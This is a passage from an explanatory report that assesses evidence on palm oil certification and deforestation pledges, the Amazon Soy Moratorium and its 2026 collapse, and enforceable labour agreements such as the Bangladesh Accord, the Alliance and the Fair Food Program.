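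Most of this research measures what happens inside company concessions, so it can easily miss smallholders. Stigler and colleagues describe growing concern that companies, mid-sized growers without permits and small farmers are clearing land outside concessions. The RSPO issued a separate standard for independent smallholders in 2019, according to *Sustainable palm oil certification inadvertently affects production efficiency in Malaysia*. But Carlson and colleagues had already warned that stricter forest rules would raise the cost of certification and could drive out small and medium-sized growers. A farmer who can't afford the audit can still sell to a less demanding buyer, and the scheme then loses whatever influence it had over that farmer's land.

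### Company pledges after 2018

Many palm oil companies went beyond certification and promised not to grow or buy palm oil from newly cleared land. These pledges also cover uncertified suppliers, so they could in principle reach the forested plantations that the RSPO had missed. Stigler and colleagues traced the pledges from companies through mills to concessions, and compared concessions linked to mill owners that had made a pledge with those linked to owners that had not.

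| Share of forest cleared for palm oil each year | 2001–12 | 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 328 concessions linked to a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% |
| 164 concessions linked to a mill owner without one | 7.12% | 0.62% |

Companies largely kept their promise, but clearing fell almost as much where the mill owner had made no promise. The difference between the two declines was 0.12 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A report that covered only the companies' own concessions would have missed this and made the promise look very successful.

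Stigler and colleagues conclude in their title that the pledges had no additional effect, but the data support a weaker conclusion. So little clearing remained to prevent that this comparison could hardly have detected even complete success. If there had been no clearing in the pledged concessions in 2018–20, the difference between the two groups would have been about 0.6 points, still smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.67.

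Clearing could have fallen for several other reasons. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of both groups' land. Palm oil prices were low in 2018–20, and the government had restricted new concessions and the clearing of deep peat, though critics doubt how well it enforced those rules. Growers without a pledge may have copied those with one. If they did, the study underestimates the effect of the pledges. By 2020 pledges covered about 83 percent of palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, so a grower who cleared forest risked losing most of the market. Stigler and colleagues tested other comparison groups and did not find convincing evidence of an effect, but they could not rule this out.

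The pledges may matter more when prices rise or the government relaxes its rules. Stigler and colleagues advise companies to keep them for that reason. This is sensible, but evidence that the pledges help more under those conditions would have to come from such a period.

### Reviews by the standard-setters

ISEAL has an obvious interest in the answer. It says on its web page that "there is no doubt" that sustainability standards drive positive change, and lists less deforestation among the benefits. But the page names no study of deforestation, and for forests it cites only the research on mammals. ISEAL also stresses that researchers have studied standards more than any other market-based tool, but the amount of research isn't evidence that standards work.

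ISEAL also produced the 2018 review by Komives and colleagues, who included academics and people from the schemes. This review is much more candid. It set criteria for including studies, gave more weight to the strongest ones, and reported that three of the four strongest FSC studies found no meaningful reduction in forest loss. Blackman and colleagues' independent survey of earlier research found similarly mixed results and noted that studies that ignored selection tended to make certification look good.

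The schemes' involvement may still have affected what the review emphasized. Its summary credits the RSPO with reducing deforestation in Indonesia's primary forests, but does not mention how little forest certified plantations held. A reader could correctly conclude that certification reduced deforestation but greatly overestimate by how much.

A newer review also reported weak evidence, although four of its nine authors worked at ISEAL. For *The Impact of Sustainability Certification Schemes and Labels on Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Harvey, Black and colleagues (2025) screened 6,286 publications, kept 41, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether certification cuts emissions. It is better to judge such reviews by whether they explain how studies were chosen and include those that found no effect than to dismiss them because of who produced them.

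### Certificates under the EU deforestation law

The EU's deforestation regulation bans imports of palm oil, timber and several other commodities from land deforested after 2020. Importers must locate the plots where the goods grew, as they must for cocoa. As adopted in 2023, the regulation lets importers use certificates as supporting information when they assess risk, but not as a replacement for their own checks. This caution is reasonable because the RSPO's earlier rules let growers clear some kinds of forest, and the FSC system lets companies mix certified wood with some uncertified wood.

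Most palm oil from Indonesian concessions will probably comply with the EU's deforestation law, according to Stigler and colleagues, because companies cleared the land long before the cut-off. A high compliance rate will therefore be poor evidence that the law has saved any forest. Proving where the oil came from may be harder than avoiding recently cleared land. The average refining company bought from 138 mills a year, and only 54 percent of the links between refiners and mills lasted through 2018–20. Companies selling to Europe may find it easiest to buy from fewer, larger suppliers, which would shut out smallholders even if they had cleared no forest since 2020.

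## When a whole industry stops buying: soy and cattle from the Amazon

In 2006, the traders who bought about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed to refuse any grown on newly cleared land. Farmers could not choose which of their land the agreement covered, whereas Indonesian palm oil companies could choose which plantations to certify and mostly chose ones with hardly any forest left. The evidence that this agreement, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, worked is stronger than for any scheme discussed so far, but most of the traders abandoned it in early 2026.

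### How the moratorium worked

In the year 2003–04, the Amazon lost more than 27,000 square kilometers of forest. On May Day 2004, protesters gathered at a new grain terminal in Santarém owned by Cargill, the largest US grain trader, according to Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017). In May 2006, Greenpeace published a report that linked Cargill and two other American traders, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation. It also named the supermarkets and fast-food chains at the end of the supply chain. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced a two-year ban on soy from newly cleared Amazon land. They kept renewing the ban and made it indefinite in 2016.

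The ban first applied to land cleared after July 2006. The parties later moved the date to July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code, which limits how much of a property its owner may clear. This excused two years of clearing, but the date did not change again, so soy from a field cleared in 2009 was still banned in 2025.

A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it used satellites to map soy fields in municipalities that grew more than a minimum amount. By 2018–19 the mapping covered 98 percent of the Amazon's soy area, according to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The group compared these maps with the government's deforestation maps and checked clearings larger than 25 hectares for soy. It then used a public registry of property boundaries and some field visits to identify whose land it was. The group put violators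 on a list, which traders had to check before buying.

Because the traders also financed many farmers, a farmer on the list could lose both a buyer and a lender. The threat was strong because the participating traders covered so much of the market. If only half the buyers had taken part, they could have bought from farmers with old fields while the other buyers bought from farmers with new clearings, and the same amount of forest might have been cleared.

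### Less soy on cleared forest

In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the share had fallen to about 1 percent by 2014, even though farmers had added 13,000 square kilometers of soy. In the Cerrado, the savanna and woodland bordering the Amazon forest, where the moratorium did not apply, 11 to 23 percent of new soy replaced native vegetation each year from 2007 to 2013.

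These figures measure where farmers planted soy, not how much forest survived. A farmer could plant on old pasture while the rancher who sold it cleared forest elsewhere. The government had also begun cracking down on deforestation in 2004, two years before the moratorium.

Gibbs and colleagues also found that at least 627 soy properties in the state of Mato Grosso had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while traders had blocked only 115 for violating it. They infer that farmers were more likely to comply with the moratorium than with Brazil's Forest Code. But the Forest Code covers a whole property, and the moratorium covered only land planted with soy, so a farmer who illegally cleared forest for cattle could still sell soy from an older field.

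### Separating the moratorium from the crackdown

*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) uses a mismatch between two boundaries. Many of the government's measures applied across the "Legal Amazon", an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado. The moratorium stopped at the edge of the Amazon biome, an ecological boundary that cuts through states and municipalities. It also mainly affected land with soil and climate suited to soy.

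On soy-suitable land in the Amazon, clearing fell from 3.2 percent a year before the moratorium to 1.1 percent in the decade after. But clearing also fell from 2.7 to about 1.3 percent in the part of the Cerrado under the same government measures, so crediting the moratorium with the whole Amazon decline would greatly overstate its effect.

The researchers used a "triple-differences" model, which subtracts one difference-in-differences estimate from another.

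| Change in yearly clearing after 2006, soy-suitable land compared with unsuitable land | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| In the Amazon, where the moratorium applied | −0.98 |
| In the neighboring Cerrado, where it did not | −0.42 |
| Difference between the two | −0.56 |
| Estimate from the full model, with additional controls | −0.66 |

The Amazon figure alone could reflect falling soy prices, which make soy land less attractive everywhere. Subtracting the Cerrado figure removes that effect. The final estimate (margin of error 0.32 points) implies that the moratorium reduced clearing by 35 percent. Over ten years it saved about 18,000 square kilometers of forest (range 9,000 to 27,000). Even the low estimate is hundreds of times the area that palm oil certification saved in Indonesia.

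The estimate assumes that no other change beginning around 2006 affected only soy-suitable land in the Amazon. Clearing followed similar trends in the compared areas from 2002 until the moratorium began, and the result held when the researchers accounted for limits on farm credit and a government blacklist of municipalities. But the moratorium explains only about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on soy-suitable Amazon land.

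The soy moratorium also depended on the government, since traders could hardly have run it without official deforestation maps and the property registry. Heilmayr and colleagues found no detectable reduction in clearing where the working group did not monitor farms and owners had not registered their property. Where farms were both monitored and registered, clearing fell by 1.53 percentage points. Monitored areas also had the most soy, so some of that difference may reflect where the traders had most influence.

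Growers' groups claim that the moratorium did not reduce Amazon deforestation. They submitted a study to Brazil's Supreme Court to support this claim, and outside specialists criticized the study's methods, according to Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026).

### Whether soy and cattle moved elsewhere

The most obvious risk was leakage into the Cerrado. Heilmayr and colleagues expected displaced farmers to stay close, so they looked for extra clearing within 100 kilometers of the boundary. They found none along the boundary as a whole, but they did find significant leakage when they looked at Mato Grosso alone.

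The Mato Grosso result deserves more weight than the reassuring average because that state grew about 85 percent of the Amazon's soy. The test also cannot detect farmers who moved to more distant parts of the Cerrado or to other countries. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge evidence that some of the pressure may have shifted to the Cerrado, but they still consider the moratorium the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever adopted.

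The other worry is that when soy farmers buy old pasture, they give ranchers the money to clear forest farther away. Heilmayr and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis only on land that had not become soy by 2017. They found no significant rise in clearing for other purposes in the Amazon, and weak evidence that it fell.

A fall in deforestation is plausible because some people clear forest for pasture hoping to sell the land to a soy farmer later, and the moratorium made that land worth less. This may also explain how a rule about soy saved forest well beyond soy farms.

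### Why cattle are harder to trace

The moratorium led to similar agreements in the cattle industry, but slaughterhouses find it harder than soy traders to monitor their suppliers. Satellites can photograph the field where soy grows, but a calf may be born on one ranch, raised on another and sold to the slaughterhouse by a third. If the slaughterhouse checks only the last ranch, the earlier ones, known as indirect suppliers, can keep clearing forest and selling cattle into its supply chain. Monitoring them requires records of each animal's movements between ranches.

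Beef purchases are also checked differently from soy purchases. Rausch and colleagues describe a beef scheme, administered by federal prosecutors, in which each company monitors its own purchases against a common protocol and hires auditors to check a sample. They warn that this can be less consistent than the single list soy traders use. In Gujarat, having companies hire their own auditors led to false pollution readings.

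The soy results don't show how well the cattle agreements worked. Those agreements applied to Amazon land whether or not it was suitable for soy, so the triple-differences method largely removes their effect from the soy estimate.

### The case against the moratorium

Farmers objected mainly that the traders' rule was stricter than the law. A landowner in the Amazon forest must generally preserve 80 percent of a property and may clear the rest, as AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) explains. The moratorium also excluded soy grown on that legally cleared land.

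Rausch and colleagues reply that the cost to farmers was small. Existing soy farms had only about 600 square kilometers of forest left that they could legally clear, and they could still expand onto about 17,000 square kilometers of older cleared land. The researchers suspect that land speculation drove much of the opposition. Their figures are good evidence about the industry as a whole, but a farmer who had cleared land legally still could not sell the crop. Two of the researchers, from WWF Brazil and Greenpeace, had a stake in the dispute because their organizations belonged to the moratorium's working group and took part in the court case.

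Growers also turned to competition law, which restricts agreements between rival companies, arguing that the traders were running a collective boycott. In August 2025 a branch of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against two trade associations and about 30 companies, according to Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026). It ordered them to suspend the moratorium or pay 250,000 reais a day. A federal court blocked that order within days, and in November a Supreme Court justice, Flávio Dino, suspended the whole case.

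The moratorium was effective because it covered most of the market, but that coverage also made it vulnerable to this charge. A single trader that refuses to buy soy from cleared land has little power over farmers, but traders with 90 percent of the market can shut them out. Rausch and colleagues found that farmers received similar prices inside and outside the areas the moratorium covered, which is evidence against price-fixing. This finding doesn't refute the boycott claim, because an agreement can exclude some sellers without changing the average price for everyone else.

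### How a tax law ended it

A 2024 Mato Grosso law brought the moratorium down without banning it. The law withdrew tax benefits from companies whose agreements restricted the expansion of farming beyond legal requirements. Justice Dino suspended the law that December, then allowed the tax provision to take effect on January 1, 2026, as Fachin (2025), another justice, recounts in his vote on the case.

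The large traders, including ADM, Cargill and the Chinese company Cofco, left that month, according to Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental* (2026). The timing suggests that taxes mattered more than the competition case, which was on hold by then. Any trader that stayed would have lost a tax benefit that its rivals could keep by leaving.

Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in August 2026. TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* (2026) reports that the court declared the moratorium constitutional and ended the cartel and damages cases, but upheld the state tax laws. Dino reasoned that companies were free to buy more selectively and that states were free to set conditions for tax benefits. Fachin, the only justice to vote against the tax laws, objected to using taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment. CADE permanently closed its case in October.

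The moratorium is legal, but most of its members have left. The president of Abiove, the main traders' association, thinks they are unlikely to return.

The moratorium lasted almost 20 years and survived Jair Bolsonaro's administration, members of which joined growers in attacking it in 2019. It had the support of a later national government, whose lawyer argued in court against the state tax laws, but it collapsed once those laws made membership expensive in the state that grew most of the Amazon's soy. Anyone judging how long a voluntary scheme will last should therefore ask which authorities can make membership more expensive, even if they cannot forbid it.

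### Clearing since the traders left

Deforestation did not jump after the traders left. From August 2025 to July 2026 the Amazon lost 3,335 square kilometers of forest, 42 percent less than the year before and the lowest figure since records began in 1988. In Mato Grosso, clearing fell by 47 percent, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Inpe* (2026).

Growers had already cited a drop in early 2026 to argue in court that forecasts of more deforestation were alarmist. Abiove replied that the drop confirmed the lasting benefits of the moratorium and public policy together. Neither conclusion follows from the totals, because they cover clearing for every purpose and five of the twelve months came before the traders left. Public enforcement was also strong. Sampi's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026) reports 76,000 inspections over four years and blocks on credit for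 people who cleared forest. Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* (2026) adds that the Amazon figure is provisional and that no single measure explains the fall.

Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the moratorium will cause 14,000 square kilometers of additional clearing over ten years, give or take 6,700. That averages 1,400 square kilometers a year, or about two-fifths of the latest year's clearing. The forecast is based on the moratorium's measured effect in an earlier period, so it may be too high while enforcement remains this strong. A better test would repeat the triple-differences comparison using data from before and after January 2026. If clearing rises on soy-suitable Amazon land relative to both unsuitable land and the Cerrado, the traders' departure is the likely cause.

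### What could replace it

Many traders still have their own promises to reduce deforestation, and European customers will continue to ask for soy from land with no recent clearing. But Tiago Reis of WWF Brazil, who co-wrote the forecast, says in Superinteressante's *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia* (2026) that the EU buys only about 15 percent of Brazil's soy. He expects traders to send that soy to Europe from land with no recent clearing and sell the rest elsewhere without checks. Europe could then meet its standard with soy from old fields but save little forest, as with palm oil.

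Rausch and colleagues prefer a new industry-wide system with the 2008 cutoff. One option is for the environment ministry to publish a list of properties with no clearing since then, which a 2023 decree already allows. A public list would make monitoring cheaper, but traders who used it to refuse legally grown soy could still lose their tax benefits. To bring traders back, states would have to change their tax laws, or customers would have to make membership worth more than the tax benefits they would lose.

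## What enforceable agreements changed in garment factories and on farms

The soy traders left the moratorium once a tax law made staying expensive. In May 2013, within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing companies that buy from Bangladesh accepted a tighter commitment, a five-year contract with two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, that the unions could enforce.

To find out whether a promise is enforceable, an evaluator should check who can bring a claim, who decides it, and what a company loses if the claim succeeds. The families of workers who died at Ali Enterprises had a claim and an office to hear it, but that office could not order the auditor to pay.

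### The Bangladesh Accord, clause by clause

The fifth clause of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) lets a union or a company take a dispute to a steering committee, which has 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Unions and companies each choose up to three members, and the ILO supplies a neutral chair, whose vote can settle a tie. Either side can then appeal the decision to binding arbitration. A court in the company's home country can enforce the award, so unions don't have to rely on Bangladeshi courts to collect from a European retailer.

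Only the parties to the contract can use this procedure. A garment worker has to persuade one of the two unions to take up the case, and campaign groups can't bring one because they signed only as witnesses. The contract sets no fine for a breach and leaves the arbitrator to decide the penalty.

In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands in The Hague. Both cases ended in settlements, so no arbitrator ruled on how much a brand must do to get a factory repaired. Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)* reports that some companies had hesitated to sign because they feared litigation, which suggests that they took the clause seriously.

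Arbitration also works better for some duties than for others, because the wording varies in precision.

| Subject | What the Accord requires | Room for argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | At least one visit to every covered factory by staff working under an independent safety inspector | Little |
| Publication | A public report on each factory, within six weeks at most | Little |
| Repairs | Brands must make their suppliers carry out the inspector's corrections on a mandatory schedule | Some, over how long major work should take |
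| Factories that refuse | Notice and warning, then an end to the business relationship | Some, over how many warnings are enough |
| Wages during repairs | Brands must require suppliers to keep paying workers for up to six months of closure | Little |
| Repair costs | Brands must negotiate terms that make repairs "financially feasible" | A great deal |
| Future orders | Brands must maintain order volumes with their main suppliers for two years | A great deal, because the duty applies only if the business is "commercially viable" |

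The Accord's inspection rules remove much of the pressure that distorts social audits. The steering committee appoints the chief inspector, who can't work for a company, union or factory while in the job. The committee may not interfere with inspections or reports unless there is clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Brands fund the program in proportion to how much they produce in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each, so no factory pays for its own inspection. A brand can submit its own inspections, but the Accord's staff still have to visit.

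Managers, the factory's safety committee and any unions there receive each report within two weeks, before the public does. At Tazreen, by contrast, an audit report was kept in a confidential database. The public could learn from an Accord report that a building lacked fire doors, but not which brands bought from the factory, because the Accord keeps that information confidential.

Under the Accord, a brand breaches its contract if it keeps ordering from a factory that refuses to make repairs. Workers can lose their jobs when a factory loses orders, so brands must make reasonable efforts to find them work with safe suppliers.

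The Accord covers all of a brand's suppliers, but to different degrees. The full program of inspection, repairs and training applies to factories that together make at least 30 percent of the brand's output in Bangladesh. Inspection and repair must cover factories making at least 65 percent of that output, including those in the full program. The remaining factories get a limited first check for serious dangers, and any that fail it move into the repair program.

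### The Alliance: enforcement against factories only

Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, ran an experiment with the Alliance's 29 member companies, which included Walmart, Gap and Target. The members accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh, and their suppliers ran 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers.

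The Alliance had considerable power over those factories because any factory that failed to make repairs or take part in training lost the business of all 29 companies at once. According to Boudreau, the Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years, more than a quarter of the number it usually covered.

But the unions had no contract with the Alliance's members. If a brand paid its suppliers too little to afford new fire doors, the unions could not take it to arbitration. So although the Alliance could credibly penalize factories, its members' own conduct depended largely on what they were willing to demand of one another.

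The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned, and 22 of its members joined a successor called Nirapon. The Alliance's worker helpline kept running and covered 860 factories by January 2026, according to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers*.

### How many hazards the factories fixed

By October 2018, inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations in factories covered by the Accord and confirmed repairs for about 90 percent of them. FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, by a Bangladeshi manufacturer, reports these figures and credits the Accord with a level of scrutiny the industry had never seen.

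More than five years after the agreement began, about 12,000 known hazards remained unrepaired. The percentage of hazards repaired counts a missing exit sign the same as a missing staircase. An evaluator should ask how many factories have at least one life-threatening defect, and how long each defect has been on the list.

These numbers have no comparison group. That matters less for fire doors than for falling emissions, because a factory rarely installs fire doors by accident, and many of these buildings had been audited for years without getting them. The improvement over time is therefore fairly persuasive evidence that the programs caused repairs, but it doesn't show how much was due to the Accord's contract rather than the government's own reforms or the fear that followed Rana Plaza.

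A better comparison would be possible because the Accord and the Alliance together covered 60 to 70 percent of the industry, while the government, with ILO support, was responsible for the rest. Engineers could visit a random sample of factories from each group and count working exits and alarms. They would need to compare buildings of similar age and size, since factories that supply large Western brands probably differed from the others even before 2013.

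### Working conditions and women's pay

Workers may end up paying for safer buildings through lower wages. *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) found that working conditions improved across Bangladesh's garment industry after Rana Plaza. Women's wages rose at first but later fell, and women became less likely to have a formal contract.

The three economists used six national labor force surveys from 2003 to 2016, as they explain on VoxEU. For each sex, they built a comparison group from other industries, weighted to resemble the garment industry before the collapse on outcomes such as wages and working conditions. They then applied difference-in-differences. The data came from household surveys, so factory managers could not coach the respondents for a visit.

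By 2016, women's wages were 20 percent lower and the share of women with a written contract had dropped by 19 percentage points, according to Evidensia's summary of the working paper. The economists argue that employers made women who earned more than the new minimum wage bear the cost of better conditions, including benefits that women used more, such as sick leave.

The 20 percent figure is not settled. The economists published a revised version of the study, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, in 2023. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector*, summarizes that version and describes the improvement much more favorably, as apparently dramatic. Anyone using the study should start with the journal article rather than the earlier numbers.

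The comparison group is reasonably strong for judging the whole response to Rana Plaza, but weak for isolating the Accord's effect. In the years when inspections began, the government also raised the minimum wage and buyers grew reluctant to use small subcontractors. The surveys also include garment workers in factories outside both programs. A fall in pay could therefore be due entirely to the minimum wage or to buyers' price pressure.

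### A randomized trial inside the Alliance

Boudreau's experiment has a much cleaner comparison, though it tests only one part of the Alliance's work. In July 2013 Bangladesh changed its labor law to require factories with at least 50 workers to have safety committees made up of equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners saw the committees as a step toward collective bargaining and resisted them. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then barely enforced them.

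The Alliance decided to make its suppliers obey this law. Because it was already introducing its programs in stages, Boudreau could choose at random which factories went first. In 2017 she assigned 41 factories to immediate enforcement and 43 to wait. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 people. All but one already had a committee on paper, but a tenth of the committees had never met, and only 15 percent had ever carried out a risk assessment.

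In the first group, two managers and two workers from each committee received two days of training. The committee then wrote a plan and spent six months carrying it out. It had to send the Alliance proof within days of each required step, and repeated failure moved the factory toward suspension. Factories did not know which group they were in. Boudreau's team visited them before the program and again about five and ten months after that first visit, interviewing randomly chosen workers, checking documents and inspecting the production floor.

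Four factories dropped out, two from each group. The table compares the remaining 80 at the second visit, except where records were missing.

| Outcome | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 standard deviations higher |
| Committees that had carried out a risk assessment | 56 percent, against 15 percent in the waiting group |
| Physical safety and safety awareness | About 0.15 standard deviations higher |
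| Visits to the factory clinic | 15 to 16 percent fewer, in 62 factories with usable records |
| Injuries in the official register | 25 percent more, but chance could explain this |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | About 0.14 standard deviations lower |
| Wages and employment | No detectable change |
| Output per hour | No sign of harm |

The safety gains in the factories were small. Workers were 9 to 18 percent more likely to have guards on their machines and to wear the required protective equipment. Clinic visits fell by about two a day for every 1,000 workers.

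Injuries recorded in the official register, however, increased, which would have misled an evaluator who relied on them. Minor injuries accounted for the increase, while recorded major injuries fell slightly. Stronger committees probably encouraged people to report accidents they would previously have ignored. For this reason, Boudreau had chosen physical conditions as her main measure of safety before seeing the results.

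The committees did not speed up building repairs. A quarter of the factories had already finished at least 90 percent of the repairs the Alliance required, and the remaining work often needed large investments. A committee can get a needle guard fitted within a few months, but getting a new staircase built is much harder.

Well-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement in compliance. In poorly managed ones, compliance hardly changed and job satisfaction fell. Boudreau suggests that workers there may have learned that their employer was unwilling or unable to cooperate with them, but her data can't confirm this.

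At the third visit, a few months after the intensive monitoring had ended, the lead in compliance was as large as before. The lead in safety had fallen to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Average job satisfaction had recovered. The waiting factories had also improved, perhaps because they expected their own turn, so the trial may understate the program's effect.

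The Alliance's own records overstated what the committees had done. Of the 36 factories that had taken part by the second visit, Boudreau's team found 13 whose committees had never done a risk assessment, though the Alliance had recorded that all 13 had. At a few of these, managers had done the assessment without the committee, and at a couple, someone had falsified the document.

The trial is good evidence that a scheme without union enforcement can change conduct. The Alliance helped pay for the trial but had no right to review or block the results. The trial doesn't measure the effect of the Alliance as a whole, because both groups of factories belonged to the Alliance and had to repair their buildings. It also doesn't show whether the Alliance worked better than the Accord, whose members had also promised to require safety committees. No worker died in any of the factories during the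 study, so Boudreau could not test whether committees prevent the kind of disaster that led to both schemes.

The result also fits the view that penalties matter. Factories complied with a law that the state had neglected to enforce, because a group of major customers could stop buying from them. The trial does not show whether those customers would keep up the threat if doing so became expensive. The Accord's arbitration clause addresses that problem.

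### The Fair Food Program

Tomato pickers in Florida developed a similar arrangement before the Accord. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization, persuaded large food companies to sign binding agreements to buy only from growers who follow a code that workers wrote. According to WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Fair Food Program* (2017), the Fair Food Program began across Florida's 30,000-acre tomato industry in 2011, and more than a dozen of the world's largest food companies have signed.

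The contract binds the buyer, and a grower who breaks the code and doesn't correct the problem can lose its participating customers. Workers teach one another about their rights and can call a complaint line in three languages at any hour, as Student/Farmworker Alliance's *FFP Impact* (2021) describes. Investigators also audit the fields and the farm offices.

Tomato buyers pay a small premium that goes toward workers' wages. This obligation is more definite than the Accord's requirement that buyers make repairs "financially feasible", because a buyer either pays the premium or doesn't.

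RAND's commentary *Campaign for Fair Food Makes a Real Difference* (2017) credits the program with the "virtual elimination" of abuses that farmworkers had long suffered, including forced labor, stolen wages and threats of violence, but it offers no comparison group to support this claim. The *2017 Annual Report* (2017) of the Fair Food Standards Council, which monitors the program, contrasts member farms with farms in Mexico and elsewhere in the United States. Those farms differ in law, crops and labor supply, so the contrast is informal at best.

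The program has signed up nearly the whole Florida tomato industry, so few similar farms remain outside it for a fair comparison. Researchers could use farms in other states or crops that joined later, if someone recorded conditions there beforehand. In 2023 the US government awarded the council $2.5 million to try the model on flower farms in Chile, Mexico and South Africa, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Example in Action*. Researchers in those countries could collect data before farms join and keep visiting similar farms that don't.

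A report by Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2023) calls the evidence of success for social responsibility and worker protection programs "thin, at best". The Fair Food Program has a far stronger enforcement design than most of these programs, but published comparisons don't yet show how much of the improvement it caused.

### Better Work

Better Work relies more on advice. The ILO and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, have run it since 2007. Its staff assess garment factories against labor standards, train managers and workers, and help the factories correct problems.

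Better Work commissioned Tufts University to evaluate its program and reports that researchers gathered nearly 15,000 survey responses from workers and 2,000 from managers in Haiti, Indonesia, Jordan, Nicaragua and Vietnam. One of their methods used randomized intervals to compare factories with different amounts of exposure to the program. If chance decides whether researchers survey a factory after one year or two, a difference between the two groups is more likely to come from the extra year in the program than from better management.

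Workers reported higher weekly take-home pay and fewer worries about overtime, according to UN News' *UN-backed programme found to improve working conditions in global garment factories* (2016). The gender pay gap narrowed, especially in participating factories in Haiti, Nicaragua and Vietnam. In Jordan, factories became less likely to use coercive practices the longer they stayed in the program (Better Work, 2016).

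This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after count but weaker than Boudreau's. Because it compares members with one another, it can't show what would have happened had they never joined. If bad factories leave early, the remaining group will also look better over time. The evidence comes largely from surveys, so managers might influence it by coaching workers. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only a contract with a union can improve conditions.

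### Cost, scope and the need for a disaster

Factory owners have a fair complaint about cost. The Accord requires brands to pay for inspections but lets them choose how to help with repairs, through prices, loans, outside donors or direct payments. A brand could therefore demand a sprinkler system and argue that the prices it already paid the factory were enough to cover it. Boudreau found that safety committees had no detectable effect on export prices, wages or productivity, but committees cost far less than rebuilding a factory.

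The Bangladesh agreements also cover a narrow set of problems. An inspector under the 2013 Accord could order a factory to replace a locked gate but had no mandate to make it pay a living wage. The narrow focus probably helped, since fire exits are easier to check than working hours. But a high repair rate does not measure pay, harassment or the right to organize.

The timing raises doubts about whether companies would accept such terms in calmer conditions. Campaigners and unions already had a workable draft before Rana Plaza, but most brands signed only after the disaster killed more than 1,100 people. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap spent much of 2011 discussing the draft and contributed to the text, but in October 2012 it chose to rely on its own program. The Florida growers, however, agreed to their code in 2010 under pressure from buyers and after the coalition had exposed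 forced labor, so a sustained campaign can sometimes win such terms without a disaster.

### The handover and the position in 2026

The RMG Sustainability Council, a national body, has carried out the inspections in Bangladesh since June 2020 (International Accord, *Annual Fee*). Factory owners, who had no seat on the original steering committee, sit on its board with brands and unions. A national body may last longer than a foreign program and have better relations with the factories. But the owners, who would have to pay for repairs, now help run the organization that orders them. The brands' promises remain in a separate contract with the unions, so an evaluator should check both whether inspectors still report serious hazards and whether brands still leave factories that ignore them.

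Inspectors had made more than 76,000 visits in Bangladesh by August 31, 2026, and recorded almost 294,000 safety findings, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. Average progress on repairs was 81 percent, and hundreds of factories still had outstanding hazards. The 2018 figure was higher, at 90 percent, but the difference doesn't prove a decline, because new factories and new types of inspection add findings, and the average of factories' progress is a different measure from the share of all violations fixed.

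Fatal accidents continue in the industry. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) reports that a gas cylinder exploded at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, near Dhaka, on September 20, 2026. An evaluator would need to know whether the Accord covered the factory and whether its inspections included gas cylinders before counting the deaths as evidence for or against it.

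The agreement has grown into an international framework with programs in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The International Accord (2026) announced in September that 300 brands from 26 countries had signed, the most so far. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from over 2,000 factories there, which employ more than 3.4 million workers. The parties renewed the framework in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more.

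| Country program, August 31, 2026 | Bangladesh | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | 246 | 143 |
| Factories | 1,759 | 452 |
| Workers | 2.8 million | 522,549 |

Companies can leave a binding agreement when its term ends. Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP did not renew their membership of the Pakistan program in 2026, according to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026). LPP works with more than 100 suppliers in Pakistan. Campaigners report that inspectors had found lockable gates, which could trap workers in a fire, at a Hugo Boss supplier and an LPP supplier, and that public repair plans listed the problem as unresolved.

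The agreement covering Bangladesh expires on December 31, 2026. The parties are preparing to negotiate its renewal, and the Accord says its 2027 fees depend on the outcome. The council could keep inspecting factories without a new agreement, but the unions would have much less power to make brands act on the findings.

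## Who controls the scheme and its rules

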